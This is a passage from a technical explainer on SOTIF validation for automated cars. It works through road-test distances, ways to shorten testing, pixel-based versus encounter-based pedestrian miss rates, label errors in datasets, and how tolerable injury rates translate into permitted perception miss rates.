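where M is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. To be cautious, engineers use the upper bound for M and the lower bound for A, which makes B longer and the criterion stricter. The reconstruction gives no values for either, so suppose M is 600 billion kilometres and A is 300,000. B is then 2 million kilometres.

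Two factors adjust this figure. The first, κ₁, is a safety margin greater than 1. The second, κ₂, is less than 1 because some collisions in the statistics followed justified braking and so don't measure how much needless braking people tolerate. With κ₁ = 2 and κ₂ = 0.5, the car may brake needlessly at most once in 2 × 2 / 0.5 = 8 million kilometres, and this rate is the acceptance criterion, A_H.

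The next step assumes that needless braking follows a Poisson distribution, meaning that events occur one at a time, independently of each other, and at a constant average rate per kilometre. The chance of driving a distance τ without an event is then e^(−A_H · τ). Setting this chance equal to a small value α gives the required distance

τ = −ln(α) / A_H

where 1 − α is the confidence level. A car that only just violates the criterion has a chance of about α of passing the test by luck, and a worse car has less.

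| Confidence | Distance without needless braking |
|---|---|
| 63% | 8 million km |
| 95% | 24 million km |
| 99% | 37 million km |

The standard does not prescribe a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues report that its example uses 67%, and that 99% would require 4.6 times the distance. That factor is correct for a starting level of 63%, which ISO used in the 2019 version because τ is then 1/A_H. For 67%, the factor would be about 4.2. At either level, a car just above the limit has about a one in three chance of passing.

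If the car brakes needlessly once before reaching the target, it fails the test. Depending on the severity, the engineers must modify the car and start a new test. They may not extend the old test, because that would give a bad system more chances to pass.

The benchmark is cautious in one respect, since most needless braking does not end in a collision. Annex C therefore also offers a refinement:

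A_H = R_HB · P(E|HB) · P(C|E) · P(S|C)

R_HB is the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour. The three probabilities are for exposure (a car is following closely), lack of control (its driver cannot stop in time) and severity (the collision is bad enough to count). If a car follows closely in one case out of five, its driver fails to stop in one out of ten, and every collision counts, the tolerable rate is 50 times higher, and the test distance needed for 95% confidence falls from 24 million kilometres to 480,000. In an earlier version of the example, ISO proposed estimating the share of braking events that end in a collision by simulating many combinations of following distance and reaction time.

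The Poisson assumption is weakest where a learned system is most likely to fail. ISO mentions a structure that always causes the car to brake excessively. A test route that avoids this structure produces none of these events, while a commuter who passes it twice a day has ten a week. The distance driven in testing is evidence only if the test route resembles customers' driving, and Betschinske and colleagues stress that engineers have to argue this separately. The sample test plan of 2019 divides driving into 50% day, 35% night and 15% dusk, and lists weather such as rain and fog, but it has no category for low sun. A car could therefore complete the plan with the sun always behind it, unless the engineers add glare as a known limit of the camera.

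### What changes for a missed pedestrian

False alarms are a natural example for an emergency brake that assists a human driver. If the system misses a pedestrian, the driver is still responsible for braking and is roughly as well off as without the system, unless they have come to rely on it. Needless braking is a danger the system adds. In a driverless car, there is no driver to brake when the segmenter misses a pedestrian, so the miss becomes the more serious hazard.

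The arithmetic also changes. A car can brake for nothing on any stretch of road, but it can only miss a person who is there. Another part of Annex C covers collisions due to late or missed detection, and Betschinske and colleagues write its approach as a product. In the terms of the illustrative car, it is

missed encounters per hour = encounters per hour × miss rate per encounter

This formula lets engineers use the miss rate in a SOTIF argument. They can estimate its two factors from different data, for example the frequency of encounters from ordinary traffic recordings and the miss rate from a labelled test set. Each estimate has its own chance of error, and these chances add up, so two estimates at 97.5% confidence support a conclusion at 95% or more. In the standard's example, the hazardous behaviour is failing to detect an object until a crash is unavoidable. Overlooking a woman in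 three frames and then braking in time would not count as hazardous behaviour under this definition.

Everyone in a car notices when it brakes for nothing, but a missed pedestrian can go unrecorded in a road test or a service record unless someone labels the images or a second sensor detects the person. For misses, the benchmark must also change from rear-end collisions to pedestrian injuries.

The miss rate and the false-alarm rate both depend on the thresholds for braking. In the 2019 example, the car brakes when the probability that an object exists and the probability of a collision both exceed set thresholds and the time to collision is short enough. Lowering the probability thresholds reduces misses but increases needless braking. A manufacturer has to meet both acceptance criteria with the same settings, so the two rates can support one safety argument only if both were measured at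 those settings.

### Attempts to shorten the road test

Test distances this long are expensive for driver assistance and, by the same derivation, infeasible for higher levels of automation. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving, suggests that a car that drives itself but can call on a driver (level 3) needs about as much road testing as current driver assistance (level 2). That amount is affordable but does not follow from the formula. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the distance without weakening the conclusion.

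| Approach | How it saves distance | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Split the acceptance criterion | Allows for hazardous behaviour that harms no one | Overlooked dependencies between the factors |
| Split the hazardous behaviour | Estimates trigger frequency and failure probability separately | Values from an older system may not hold for the new one |
| Redundant channels | Gives each channel a looser target | Channels may share a weakness |
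| Lower confidence | Accepts weaker evidence | Hard to justify |
| Sequential testing | Lets a test continue after a failure | Easy to set up with the wrong hypotheses |
| Bayesian statistics | Adds earlier knowledge to the test result | No standard way to put that knowledge into numbers |
| High-yield routes | Seeks out roads where failures are likelier | No proven correction for the biased sample |
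| Extreme value analysis | Predicts rare failures from near misses | Results depend on how engineers measure "near" |
| Replay of recordings | Runs new software on old data | New cameras need new recordings |
| Scenario-based testing | Replaces distance with selected scenes | No accepted threshold for sufficient coverage |

They conclude that every approach has missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and that none can fully replace road testing. They describe their ratings as subjective. However, the automotive supplier Continental funded the work and two of its employees took part, so the team had good reason to welcome a shorter test.

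Some methods of reducing the test distance save less than they appear to. At 99% confidence, sequential testing can require less distance than the standard formula's minimum only if engineers accept a chance of more than about 92% that they will reject a system as good as the one they hope to confirm. Bayesian statistics combines the test data with a prior, which describes what the engineers believed before the test. With Jeffreys' prior, a common choice, the distance required at 95% confidence is about 36% shorter than with a flat prior, although the car has performed no better. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior, which gives the same distance as the standard formula, until there is an agreed method for including earlier knowledge.

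Replay is the most useful approach for a segmenter. After retraining, engineers can run the new weights on every stored image of a pedestrian, provided the camera and its mounting are unchanged and they have validated the replay. They then don't need a new test drive for each software version. That need is a major obstacle to a "proven in use" claim under ISO 26262. But old recordings gradually become less representative as traffic changes.

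### Undefined terms and proposed repairs

A clear limit on hazardous behaviour requires a clear definition of the term. Putze and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, traced the definitions in the SOTIF standard and found that neither it nor ISO 26262 defines hazardous behaviour. The SOTIF standard's definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on the term. Its diagrams show hazardous behaviour as the product of a functional insufficiency and a triggering condition, but using them as a definition would be circular. SOTIF is itself defined through hazards and functional insufficiencies, so it is not clearly defined either.

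| Term | Problem | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Depends on "hazardous behaviour" | A potential source of harm, whatever its cause |
| Hazardous behaviour | No definition | Behaviour of the function that can lead to a hazard |
| Hazardous event | May be a moment or a longer situation | A point in time at which a hazard meets a scenario where it can cause harm |
| Exposure | Refers to failures, which SOTIF excludes | Being in a scenario where the hazardous behaviour could cause harm |
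| Occurrence | Appears in diagrams without a definition | The probability of encountering a triggering condition in operation |
| Controllability | Counts only the reactions of people | Include the system's own reactions |

The repaired definitions are built one by one on harm, which has an independent definition. Engineers who already agree on what happened to the pedestrian in low sun could work without the repairs, but the gaps matter more when a manufacturer and an assessor have to agree on a count. If a car starts braking late and stops just short of the pedestrian, one of them may record hazardous behaviour and the other a success. Under the proposed definition, someone must still decide how late is too late, but it is clear that the decision is about the car's behaviour and not the label map.

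Putze and colleagues also object that SOTIF drops exposure from the risk evaluation and reduces severity and controllability to yes-or-no questions. They call this a regression from the ASIL scheme and find no rationale for it, although the change keeps rare but deadly hazards from receiving the equivalent of a QM rating.

The refined formula in Annex C has three further faults, according to the same analysis. Its probabilities omit some of the conditions they depend on. It covers a single hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same injury. And it treats exposure and controllability as known from field data, although the system itself influences them. A car whose route planner prefers streets near schools will meet more children. The proposed replacement adds up all the known paths to a harm H:

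P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B|T) · P(E|B,T) · P(H|E,B,T)

T is a triggering condition, B a hazardous behaviour and E a hazardous event. For the illustrative car, the sum would include terms for low sun, darkness, and a person half hidden by a van. The manufacturer would need the segmenter's miss rate under each condition instead of one average, because each rate would help determine P(B|T) for that condition. The sum is an upper bound because the terms may overlap.

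The inequality holds only if every injury results from a combination the engineers have identified, so it covers area 2 but not area 3. A sum over known triggering conditions can't replace a test on randomly sampled encounters when nobody can list the network's weaknesses in advance.

ISO has begun work on a second edition. DIN lists the project under ISO's working group on functional safety, with a start date of 14 October 2025. The project reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, and ISO lists the same scope for it as in 2022. The definitions and the Annex C formulas could still change, but manufacturers have to work with the 2022 text until ISO publishes the new edition.

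## What counts as a miss in a segmented image

A SOTIF argument about missed pedestrians uses the number of encounters per hour multiplied by the miss rate per encounter, but researchers usually score segmenters by the pixel. Deriving a miss rate per encounter from pixel-level results requires several decisions, which together can change the measured rate for the same network by a large factor.

### Scores that count pixels

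Engineers score a segmenter by comparing its label map with one that people drew by hand. For the class "person", a true positive (TP) is a pixel with that label in both maps. A false negative (FN) is a pixel on a person to which the network gave another label, and a false positive (FP) is a pixel that the network wrongly labelled "person". The common scores are

pixel accuracy = correctly labelled pixels / all pixels

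recall = TP / (TP + FN)

intersection over union (IoU) = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

The miss rate per pixel is 1 − recall. Most papers report mean IoU first, which is the IoU averaged over all classes. *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) warns that high pixel accuracy does not necessarily mean good segmentation. For example, a network can miss a distant pedestrian entirely and still have high pixel accuracy, because the pedestrian covers so few pixels.

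In a 2048 by 1024 pixel image from a camera with a focal length of 2,200 pixels, an object h metres tall and d metres away appears 2,200 · h / d pixels tall. A person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, standing 50 metres away, covers about 75 by 22 pixels, or 0.08% of the image. If the network misses this person entirely, pixel accuracy drops from, say, 96.00% to 95.92%.

IoU for "person" leaves out the large areas of correctly labelled road and sky, but people close to the camera dominate it. Someone 10 metres away covers about 41,000 pixels. If the network labels that person perfectly but misses the distant pedestrian, recall and IoU are both 96%. If the distant pedestrian is alone in the image, and the network finds them but trims one pixel all the way round the outline, IoU is 88%, although the network missed nobody.

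Averaging over classes dilutes the error further. Researchers usually score Cityscapes on 19 classes, so if a segmenter with an IoU of 60% for "person" missed every person in the test images, its mean IoU would fall by only about three points.

Some researchers use scores that weight recall more heavily than precision. *Early-Fusion Cue Analysis for Thin-Obstacle Semantic Segmentation in UAV Navigation* (2026) uses F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R), where R is recall and P is precision, TP / (TP + FP). A network with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.5 scores 0.78, while one with the two values swapped scores 0.55. But F₂ still counts pixels, so one nearby person can outweigh 20 distant ones.

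### From pixels to a missed encounter

The planner receives regions, so engineers first have to decide what counts as one. They choose the rule that turns scores into labels, and usually a minimum size below which the software discards a region as noise. If the minimum is 100 pixels, the software discards a correctly labelled 80-pixel patch on the distant pedestrian's coat, and a partial detection becomes a miss.

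The next threshold is how much of a person a region must cover to count as a detection. One pixel is the most lenient choice, and half of the person's pixels is a stricter, common-sense one. Neither is obviously right. A planner that brakes for any region in its path may need only a few pixels, but if those pixels are on an outstretched arm, it may misjudge where the person is. Groups cause another problem. If an adult and a child walk side by side and the network detects only the adult, a test that treats the pair as one region records no miss. Engineers need labels that separate individuals to count the child as a miss.

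Testers must also decide which people count. A test that includes everyone in the image counts people on balconies and behind fences. A test limited to the strip of road directly ahead is too narrow, because people move. At 50 km/h, a car takes 3.6 seconds to cover 50 metres, while a pedestrian walks about 5 metres. Someone well outside the car's path when the camera records the image may therefore be in it when the car arrives. Widening the zone also adds people the car would never have hit, which can raise or lower the miss rate depending on how well the network detects them.

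Finally, engineers have to choose how long a miss must last to count. Suppose the illustrative car brakes at 7 m/s² and needs half a second to react. From 50 km/h it stops in about 21 metres. In an encounter that begins three seconds before impact, it can stop in time only if it has enough information by the end of the first 15 of the 30 frames. If it doesn't, detecting the pedestrian in every later frame will not prevent the collision.

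The number of detections needed depends on the planner. Suppose it brakes only after three consecutive detections, to avoid braking for a momentary false detection. If the network repeatedly detects a pedestrian in two frames and misses them in the third, the planner never brakes. A planner that reacts to a single detection would brake, so the same network would miss no encounter. A safety case can describe the repeated misses in the first case as a misperception pattern, which is a series of perception errors that leads to dangerous behaviour.

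The following invented test shows how much the results can differ. It contains 1,000 encounters of 30 frames each, and its images also include people the car does not have to brake for. A "view" is one person in one frame.

| What counts as a miss | Misses | Out of | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than half of the person labelled, anyone in view | 18,000 | 120,000 views | 15% |
| No pixel of the person labelled, anyone in view | 7,200 | 120,000 views | 6% |
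| No pixel labelled, only people the car must brake for | 900 | 30,000 views | 3% |
| Too few detections to stop in time | 4 | 1,000 encounters | 0.4% |

Only the last rate belongs in the SOTIF formula. Engineers can't calculate it from the third, because misses in frames of the same encounter depend on each other. If the network missed the object in 3% of the frames of each encounter, the car would probably brake in all 1,000. The same 3% could also come from missing the object in every frame of 30 encounters, and the car would then fail to brake in those 30.

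### Measures built around safety

Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, propose a test that classifies each segmented image as safe or unsafe. It starts from a map of all wrongly labelled pixels and works in three steps:

1. Delete errors outside a critical region. In their trial this region is at the bottom centre of the image, with 70% of its height and 60% of its width.
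2. Delete errors on the border between two objects if the network chose the class on the other side of the border. A planner that keeps a safety margin around objects can tolerate these.
3. Slide a square window over the remaining errors. If wrong pixels fill at least a share α of any window, the image is unsafe. The smallest window is 20 by 20 pixels in the trial, and α is 0.5.

The third step has to include larger windows, because errors that are sparse in every small window can still be dense in a larger one. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, no 2 by 2 window contains more than one error (25%), but a 3 by 3 window contains four (44%). Trying every size would take too long, so they use the number of errors to limit the window size. If an image has 10,000 wrong pixels and α is 0.5, a window of 142 by 142 pixels or more can't be half full of errors, so the search can start at 141.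 If the worst window of that size contains 1,000 errors, the next size to try is 44.

A small network trained on Cityscapes segmented one image with a pixel accuracy of 0.86 and another with 0.84, but the first result is unsafe and the second is safe. Pixel accuracy can therefore rank an unsafe result above a safe one, though two examples cannot show how often the test itself is right.

With the camera described above, these settings would flag a pedestrian whom the network missed entirely, out to about 90 metres, if the person stood in the critical region. Ten metres ahead, that region extends only 2.8 metres to either side, so it leaves out people in the path of a car turning at a junction. The test also gives every confusion the same weight, so mistaking a bus for a truck counts as much as mistaking a person for road. Cheng and colleagues present this as a generic version and encourage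 others to add weights. Their test rates one image at a time, so its results still have to be converted from frames to encounters.

Recent measures use more information about the traffic situation. *EPSM* (2025) rates a missed object by how soon a collision would happen and how severe it would be. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates each miss and each false alarm by how hard the car has to brake or swerve as a result. In an example from *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), a detector finds five of nine road users and raises no false alarms, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 56%. Its safety score is 0 because one of the road users it misses is a cyclist who would probably die in a collision.

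A better measure should predict collisions, but few papers check whether theirs does. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) does so by comparing its score with the collision rate in a simulation where the car's reactions affect what happens next. However, these newer measures rate detectors that give each object a position in space. A label map contains no distances, so engineers would need depth from another source before they could apply these measures to a segmenter.

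### Fewer misses, more false alarms

A manufacturer can lower the miss rate without retraining the network by changing the rule that turns the network's scores into labels. The usual rule picks the class with the highest score. This minimises the expected number of wrong pixels, so it treats missing a person pixel and falsely labelling a pixel as a person as equally bad. *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* (2019) presents the choice of how to weight these errors as an ethical one, and a manufacturer that keeps the usual rule is also making that choice.

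In *MetaFusion*, Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) measured the trade-off on the 500 Cityscapes validation images. They combined pedestrians and riders into one class, "human", and compared the highest-score rule with the alternative that divides each score by how common the class is. They also tested a compromise in which a second, much smaller model checks every region that only the alternative rule labels "human". It removes regions that look false based on their position, the classes around them and the network's uncertainty. A region counted as correct if even one of its pixels lay on a labelled human.

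| Rule | Overlooked humans | False regions | Extra false regions per miss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 839 | 865 | – |
| Divided by class frequency | 476 | 4,885 | 11.1 |
| Divided, then filtered | 553 | 1,606 | 2.6 |

The filter keeps most of the benefit with about a quarter of the downside. The network misses a third fewer people, but mean IoU falls from 68.4% to 68.0%, so a team that selected its software by mean IoU would have rejected the improvement.

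Even under the most permissive rule, the network overlooks 476 people, more than half of the original number. With a stronger network, Chan and colleagues counted 679 misses under the highest-score rule and 421 under the alternative. Changing the rule therefore helps only where the network gave "person" a noticeable score.

The extra false regions matter because they can make the car brake unnecessarily. The ISO 26262 hazard analysis of perception networks in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) includes both undetected objects and false obstacles that trigger wrong manoeuvres. The analysis treats false obstacles as easier to control because a driver may be able to intervene, but a driverless car has no driver to do this.

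At 10 frames per second, the first row of the table corresponds to roughly 62,000 false regions per hour and the second to roughly 350,000. Most would be too small, too brief or too far from the car's path to matter. If one in a million made the car brake, it would brake needlessly about every 16 hours (800 km at 50 km/h) under the highest-score rule and about every three hours (140 km) under the alternative. The worked example for Annex C of the SOTIF standard allowed only one such event in 8 million km.

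### Errors in the human labels

All these counts rest on the assumption that the hand-drawn map is correct. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, tested that assumption by relabelling four well-known image collections. Several people in turn marked every object they could see, others drew boxes around the objects, and at least 11 people voted on the class of each. Experts then searched a sample of images for objects still unmarked.

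The original Cityscapes labels lacked 11.1% of visible objects, and the new ones still lacked 3.8%. For KITTI, another collection of street scenes, the original labels lacked 41.5% and the new ones 11.6%. The KITTI figures are high partly because the experts also counted objects in areas that the original labellers had deliberately left out. Most missing objects were small, partly hidden or crowded together.

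Omissions from the labels can hide a network's misses. Suppose a test contains 1,000 people and the labels omit 38 of them. The network misses 10 of the labelled people and 20 of the unlabelled ones, who are hard for both humans and networks to see. The measured miss rate is 10 in 962, or about 1%, but the true rate is 30 in 1,000, or 3%.

Labels can also mark a person who is not there, such as a figure on a poster. If one label in 1,000 is wrong in this way, a perfect network appears to miss 0.1% of people. Engineers can correct this error with little effort by rechecking every case where the network's output differs from the label. This review will not find a person whom both the labeller and the network missed, because the output and the label match there.

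Automated searches for label errors have a similar limit, because many rely on a network's own predictions. Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, reviewed the suggestions of two such methods and confirmed 459 errors in Cityscapes' 500 validation images, but did not claim to have found them all. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, and that its search missed up to 66% of the label errors.

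The problem is smaller for people close to the car. When Penquitt, Klees and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the voters largely agreed, the missing objects in KITTI fell from 57.4% of the original number of labels to 2.4%, and in Cityscapes from 8.4% to 3.6%. With the example camera, an adult is 40 pixels tall at about 94 metres, far beyond the distance at which the illustrative car has to brake. Labels for people in the car's path may therefore be much better than these averages. But to demonstrate a miss rate of one in 10,000, a manufacturer has to show that fewer than one person in 10,000 is missing from the labels, and labels that are wrong in a few cases per hundred are far too inaccurate for that.

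### What current networks achieve

Published results from 2026 give IoU, not the share of people missed. *Semantic Prism* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares several networks on Cityscapes, and the best reached a mean IoU of 77.9% overall and 71.0% on thin and rare classes. *U-SEG* (2026) gives 77.4% for a version of that network with a different encoder. Cai and colleagues' own network scored 72.1% on Cityscapes and 46.9% on images from adverse conditions that it was not trained on.

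*RAHF-Net* (Lin, Weng et al., 2026) combines camera and lidar data and reports results for pedestrians separately. On the street scenes of KITTI-360, the network reached an IoU of 94.9% for road and 60.0% for pedestrians. A second dataset with difficult conditions included over-exposed images, which resemble what a camera records when it faces a low sun. Between sunny and over-exposed images, mean IoU fell by four points, from 60.3% to 56.2%, while pedestrian IoU fell by 15, from 72.7% to 57.5%. In under-exposed images, pedestrian IoU was 45.4%.

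An IoU of 60% for pedestrians means that the network labelled at least 60% of all pedestrian pixels correctly. Recall is never lower than IoU, because the two formulas differ only in the false positives that IoU adds to the denominator. However, IoU does not measure the share of pedestrians that the network missed. A network with the published score could have found every pedestrian but drawn ragged outlines, or drawn the nearby ones perfectly and missed most of the distant ones. These two cases have very different consequences for safety.

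### Driving models without a label map

Some newer driving systems have no segmenter. In a vision-language-action model, one large network turns camera images into a path for the car to follow, often with a sentence explaining it. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, tested one such model, Nvidia's Alpamayo R1, on 1,996 real driving clips. They added noise or fog to the images, or changed the brightness, and measured how far the planned path moved. The path moved about five times as far when the model's explanation changed as when it stayed the same, but the amount of wording that changed did not predict how far the path moved.

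A planner that outputs a path and an explanation, with no segmented regions, has no perception misses to count. If the explanation leaves out a pedestrian, that is weak evidence of a miss, because the path may still avoid the person. Priyadershi and Frtunikj of Nvidia note that automotive safety standards do not yet cover such planners, and they use SOTIF as the closest available framework.

Researchers can train a small additional decoder to extract a label map from a driving model's internal features. *Orbis 2* (2026) did this for a model that predicts how driving scenes develop, and obtained an IoU of 95.9% for road, 52.7% for persons and 28.2% for riders. A miss in this map may come from the decoder rather than the driving model, and even when the map shows a person, that information may not affect the driving.

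The alternative is to test the behaviour directly. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses scenes in which a pedestrian suddenly emerges. It queries the model at several moments, from half a second before the pedestrian appears to midway through braking, and checks whether the planned path would touch a circle of radius 0.3 metres around the pedestrian. It also records whether the model brakes when it should and whether it brakes before there is any reason to. This kind of test gives a rate of planned collisions from all causes, so engineers can't tell from a planned collision alone whether the model failed to detect the pedestrian or detected them and planned badly.

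## From an acceptable accident rate to a permitted miss rate

The illustrative car's acceptance criterion is 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour. Because a test of the segmenter counts misses instead, the manufacturer has to convert the criterion into a performance target, which limits the errors of one part of the system.

### The permitted rate for the illustrative car

For missed pedestrians, the conversion starts from a product:

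injuries per hour = encounters per hour × probability of a miss per encounter × probability that a miss causes injury

The illustrative car has one encounter per hour, and one missed encounter in ten ends in injury. Solving for the miss probability gives

permitted miss probability = 10⁻⁷ / (1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁶ per encounter

The segmenter is allowed to miss at most one encounter in a million. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing AI-based driving under SOTIF, uses a similar target. It sets an upper bound on the probability of hazardous behaviour, given that the car is in a scenario where that behaviour can cause a crash.

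The permitted miss probability changes in proportion to each input. The table shows its value when one input changes tenfold and the others stay the same.

| Input | Base value | Input ten times lower | Input ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable injuries per hour | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Encounters per hour | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Probability that a miss causes injury | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |

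If all three inputs shift tenfold in the unfavourable direction, the limit is 10⁻⁹, and if they all shift tenfold in the favourable direction, it is 10⁻³. The same segmenter could therefore pass or fail by a wide margin depending on figures that have nothing to do with its quality. Errors of this size are easy to make, because a car in a busy town centre may have to brake for someone every few minutes, and the chance that a miss causes injury varies with speed and with how quickly people can get out of the way.

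The last input must also be an average over missed encounters, which can differ from the average over all encounters. Suppose 90% of encounters happen by day, when 5% of misses would cause injury, and 10% happen at night, when 55% would. The average over all encounters is 10%, as in the base case. But if the segmenter misses people only at night, 55% of its misses cause injury, and the permitted miss probability falls to 1.8 × 10⁻⁷.

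The calculation also allots the whole tolerable rate to the segmenter, but a planner that reacts wrongly to a correctly labelled pedestrian causes injuries too. If the manufacturer reserves half of the rate for such errors, the segmenter's limit drops to 5 × 10⁻⁷.

### A calculation with motorway data

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, made a similar calculation with recorded traffic. MTBF stands for mean time between failures, and a failure here is a collision. The team, from Intel and its driving-technology company Mobileye, multiplied the rate of perception errors by the share of driving time in which such an error would cause a collision:

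λ = λₚ · κ

λ is the collision rate, λₚ the rate of perception errors and κ the share of time in dangerous situations. The inverse of λ is the mean time between collisions.

They estimated κ from HighD, which contains 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. They considered only failures to detect the vehicle ahead, because a false alarm in this traffic would have to last more than a second to cause a severe collision. A situation counted as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the car behind was closing in fast enough to reach it within five seconds. They calculated the share of such situations in three speed ranges.

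| Speed (km/h) | Share of driving time | Share of that time in dangerous situations |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 | 12.6% | 11.5% |

Multiplying the two shares in each row and adding the products gives κ = 0.199. The paper's text gives 0.176, which is the figure for the middle speed range alone, but the permitted error rates derived in the paper agree with 0.199.

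The benchmark is human driving. In 2019, Germany recorded 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries on its motorways, over 252.8 billion kilometres of driving. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one such accident in about 130,000 hours. Oboril and colleagues put the human rate at one severe accident in about 100,000 hours and suggest that an automated car should be 10 to 100 times better.

| Target time between severe collisions | Permitted severe misses per hour |
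|---|---|
| 10⁴ hours | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁵ hours (roughly human) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁶ hours | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁷ hours | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

To match human drivers, the perception system may make at most one severe miss in 20,000 hours. These limits are per hour of driving, but the illustrative car's limit of 10⁻⁶ is per encounter, so the two are not directly comparable.

The team then estimated λₚ for a real detector, PointPillars, a network that finds objects in lidar data. They ran it on 1.4 hours of recordings published by the ride-hailing company Lyft because they knew of no large enough public motorway dataset. They assumed the worst case, in which every missed vehicle was stationary and the car was driving at the speed limit. Three misses, lasting 17 frames in total, would have led to a severe collision.

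Seventeen missed frames in 5,040 seconds is 12.1 per hour. The paper prints this as 12.1 errors per second, but its final result fits only the hourly figure. Multiplying the hourly figure by 0.199 gives 2.4 severe collisions per hour, or one every 25 minutes. The measured rate is about 240,000 times the limit for human-level safety. Oboril and colleagues point out that PointPillars is an academic detector with a recall of about 90%, and that a production car would combine several sensors. Three misses are also too few for a reliable rate, so the test mainly illustrates the method.

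The method depends on two assumptions that could change the result considerably if they are wrong. One is that perception errors and dangerous situations occur independently. Heavy rain can break this assumption, because it makes drivers brake and also hides their cars. But even if every severe miss happened in a dangerous situation, collisions would be only about five times as frequent as the formula predicts.

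The other assumption is that every frame is a new situation. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats one miss lasting 500 frames the same as 100 misses of five frames each. Counting the three misses in the Lyft data as three events instead of 17 would have raised the expected time between collisions from 25 minutes to 2.3 hours. Counting frames also makes the result depend on the sensor's frame rate. The Lyft data was recorded at five frames per second, and at ten the same three misses would have produced about twice as many missed frames.

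### How often a miss leads to an accident

Some of the same researchers later worked with City St George's, University of London, on a model that includes how long a miss lasts. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car that switches at random between fast and slow driving, between junctions and open road, and between braking and not braking. Whenever the car has to brake, it may fail to detect the hazard for a while. The average delay before detection ranges from 0.8 seconds in fast driving on open road to 2.9 seconds in slow driving at a junction.

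In one experiment, the car overlooked one hazard in 1,000 and otherwise drove perfectly. After 9,100 hours, the probability of a serious accident was 0.1% and the probability of a minor one was 0.12%. Together, these amount to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour. This rate is not far above the illustrative car's limit, even though the car in the experiment overlooked hazards 1,000 times as often as the illustrative car is allowed to.

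The two results differ because nearly all overlooked hazards in the model end harmlessly. Even if the simulated car had to brake only once an hour, fewer than one overlooked hazard in 4,000 would lead to an accident. For the illustrative car, the assumed figure is one in ten. Popov and colleagues count any deceleration of at least 2 m/s² as a response to a hazard, which includes much ordinary braking, whereas the illustrative car's encounters are only those with a person it would otherwise endanger. A permitted miss rate therefore can't be interpreted without its definition of an encounter.

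They also warn that the rate at which overlooked hazards turn into accidents may be impossible to measure accurately, and they recommend trying a range of values. The probability that a miss causes injury therefore matters as much as the miss rate and is much harder to observe. Their severity scale would not suit the illustrative car either. Because it is based on crashes between cars, it classes every collision below 15 m/s (54 km/h) as minor, but a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h may die.

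Popov and colleagues judge from common image classification benchmarks that missing only one hazard in 1,000, or even one in 10,000, is "likely very optimistic". The illustrative car's limit is 100 times stricter than one in 10,000.

### From missed frames to a missed encounter

Developers usually test a network on single frames, so they want to calculate the miss rate per encounter from the miss rate per frame. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes a template for this part of a safety case, called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). The template, by researchers from the University of Waterloo and the car supplier Denso, is meant to connect claims about the whole car, such as its crash rate, with claims about one network, such as its recall.

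The template begins with a bound on the probability that the car is in a crash caused by perception errors at any given moment. Engineers then break this bound down in four steps:

1. They divide the crashes by scenario, such as approaching a stopped car, and set aside a remainder for scenarios they have not identified.
2. For each scenario, they multiply three bounds: how often the scenario occurs, how often a dangerous series of errors occurs in it, and how often such a series ends in a crash.
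3. They divide the second of these bounds by viewing conditions, such as crowded and uncrowded scenes.
4. They calculate the probability of a dangerous series from the miss rate in single frames.

Engineers must also show that no other series of errors could cause the crash. For the remainder in step 1, Salay and colleagues suggest using a list of crash scenarios from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. The list covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and the remaining 0.6% would be the basis for the bound. This approach assumes that automated cars crash in the same kinds of situations as human drivers, but a network may fail in scenes that no human driver finds difficult.

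In the worked example, a car approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h and detects it with PointPillars at ten frames per second. A tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame, keeps a detected car on its list until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames, and braking stops only then. In the worst case, a crash becomes unavoidable after 0.48 seconds without braking, rounded up to five frames. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames. The approach lasts at most 55 frames.

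If p is the probability of a miss in one frame and the frames are independent, the probability of 14 or more misses is

P = Σ C(55, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. Salay and colleagues estimated p on frames from the KITTI street scenes and added a margin for sampling error at 99% confidence. A scene counted as crowded if it had more than ten objects within 40 metres.

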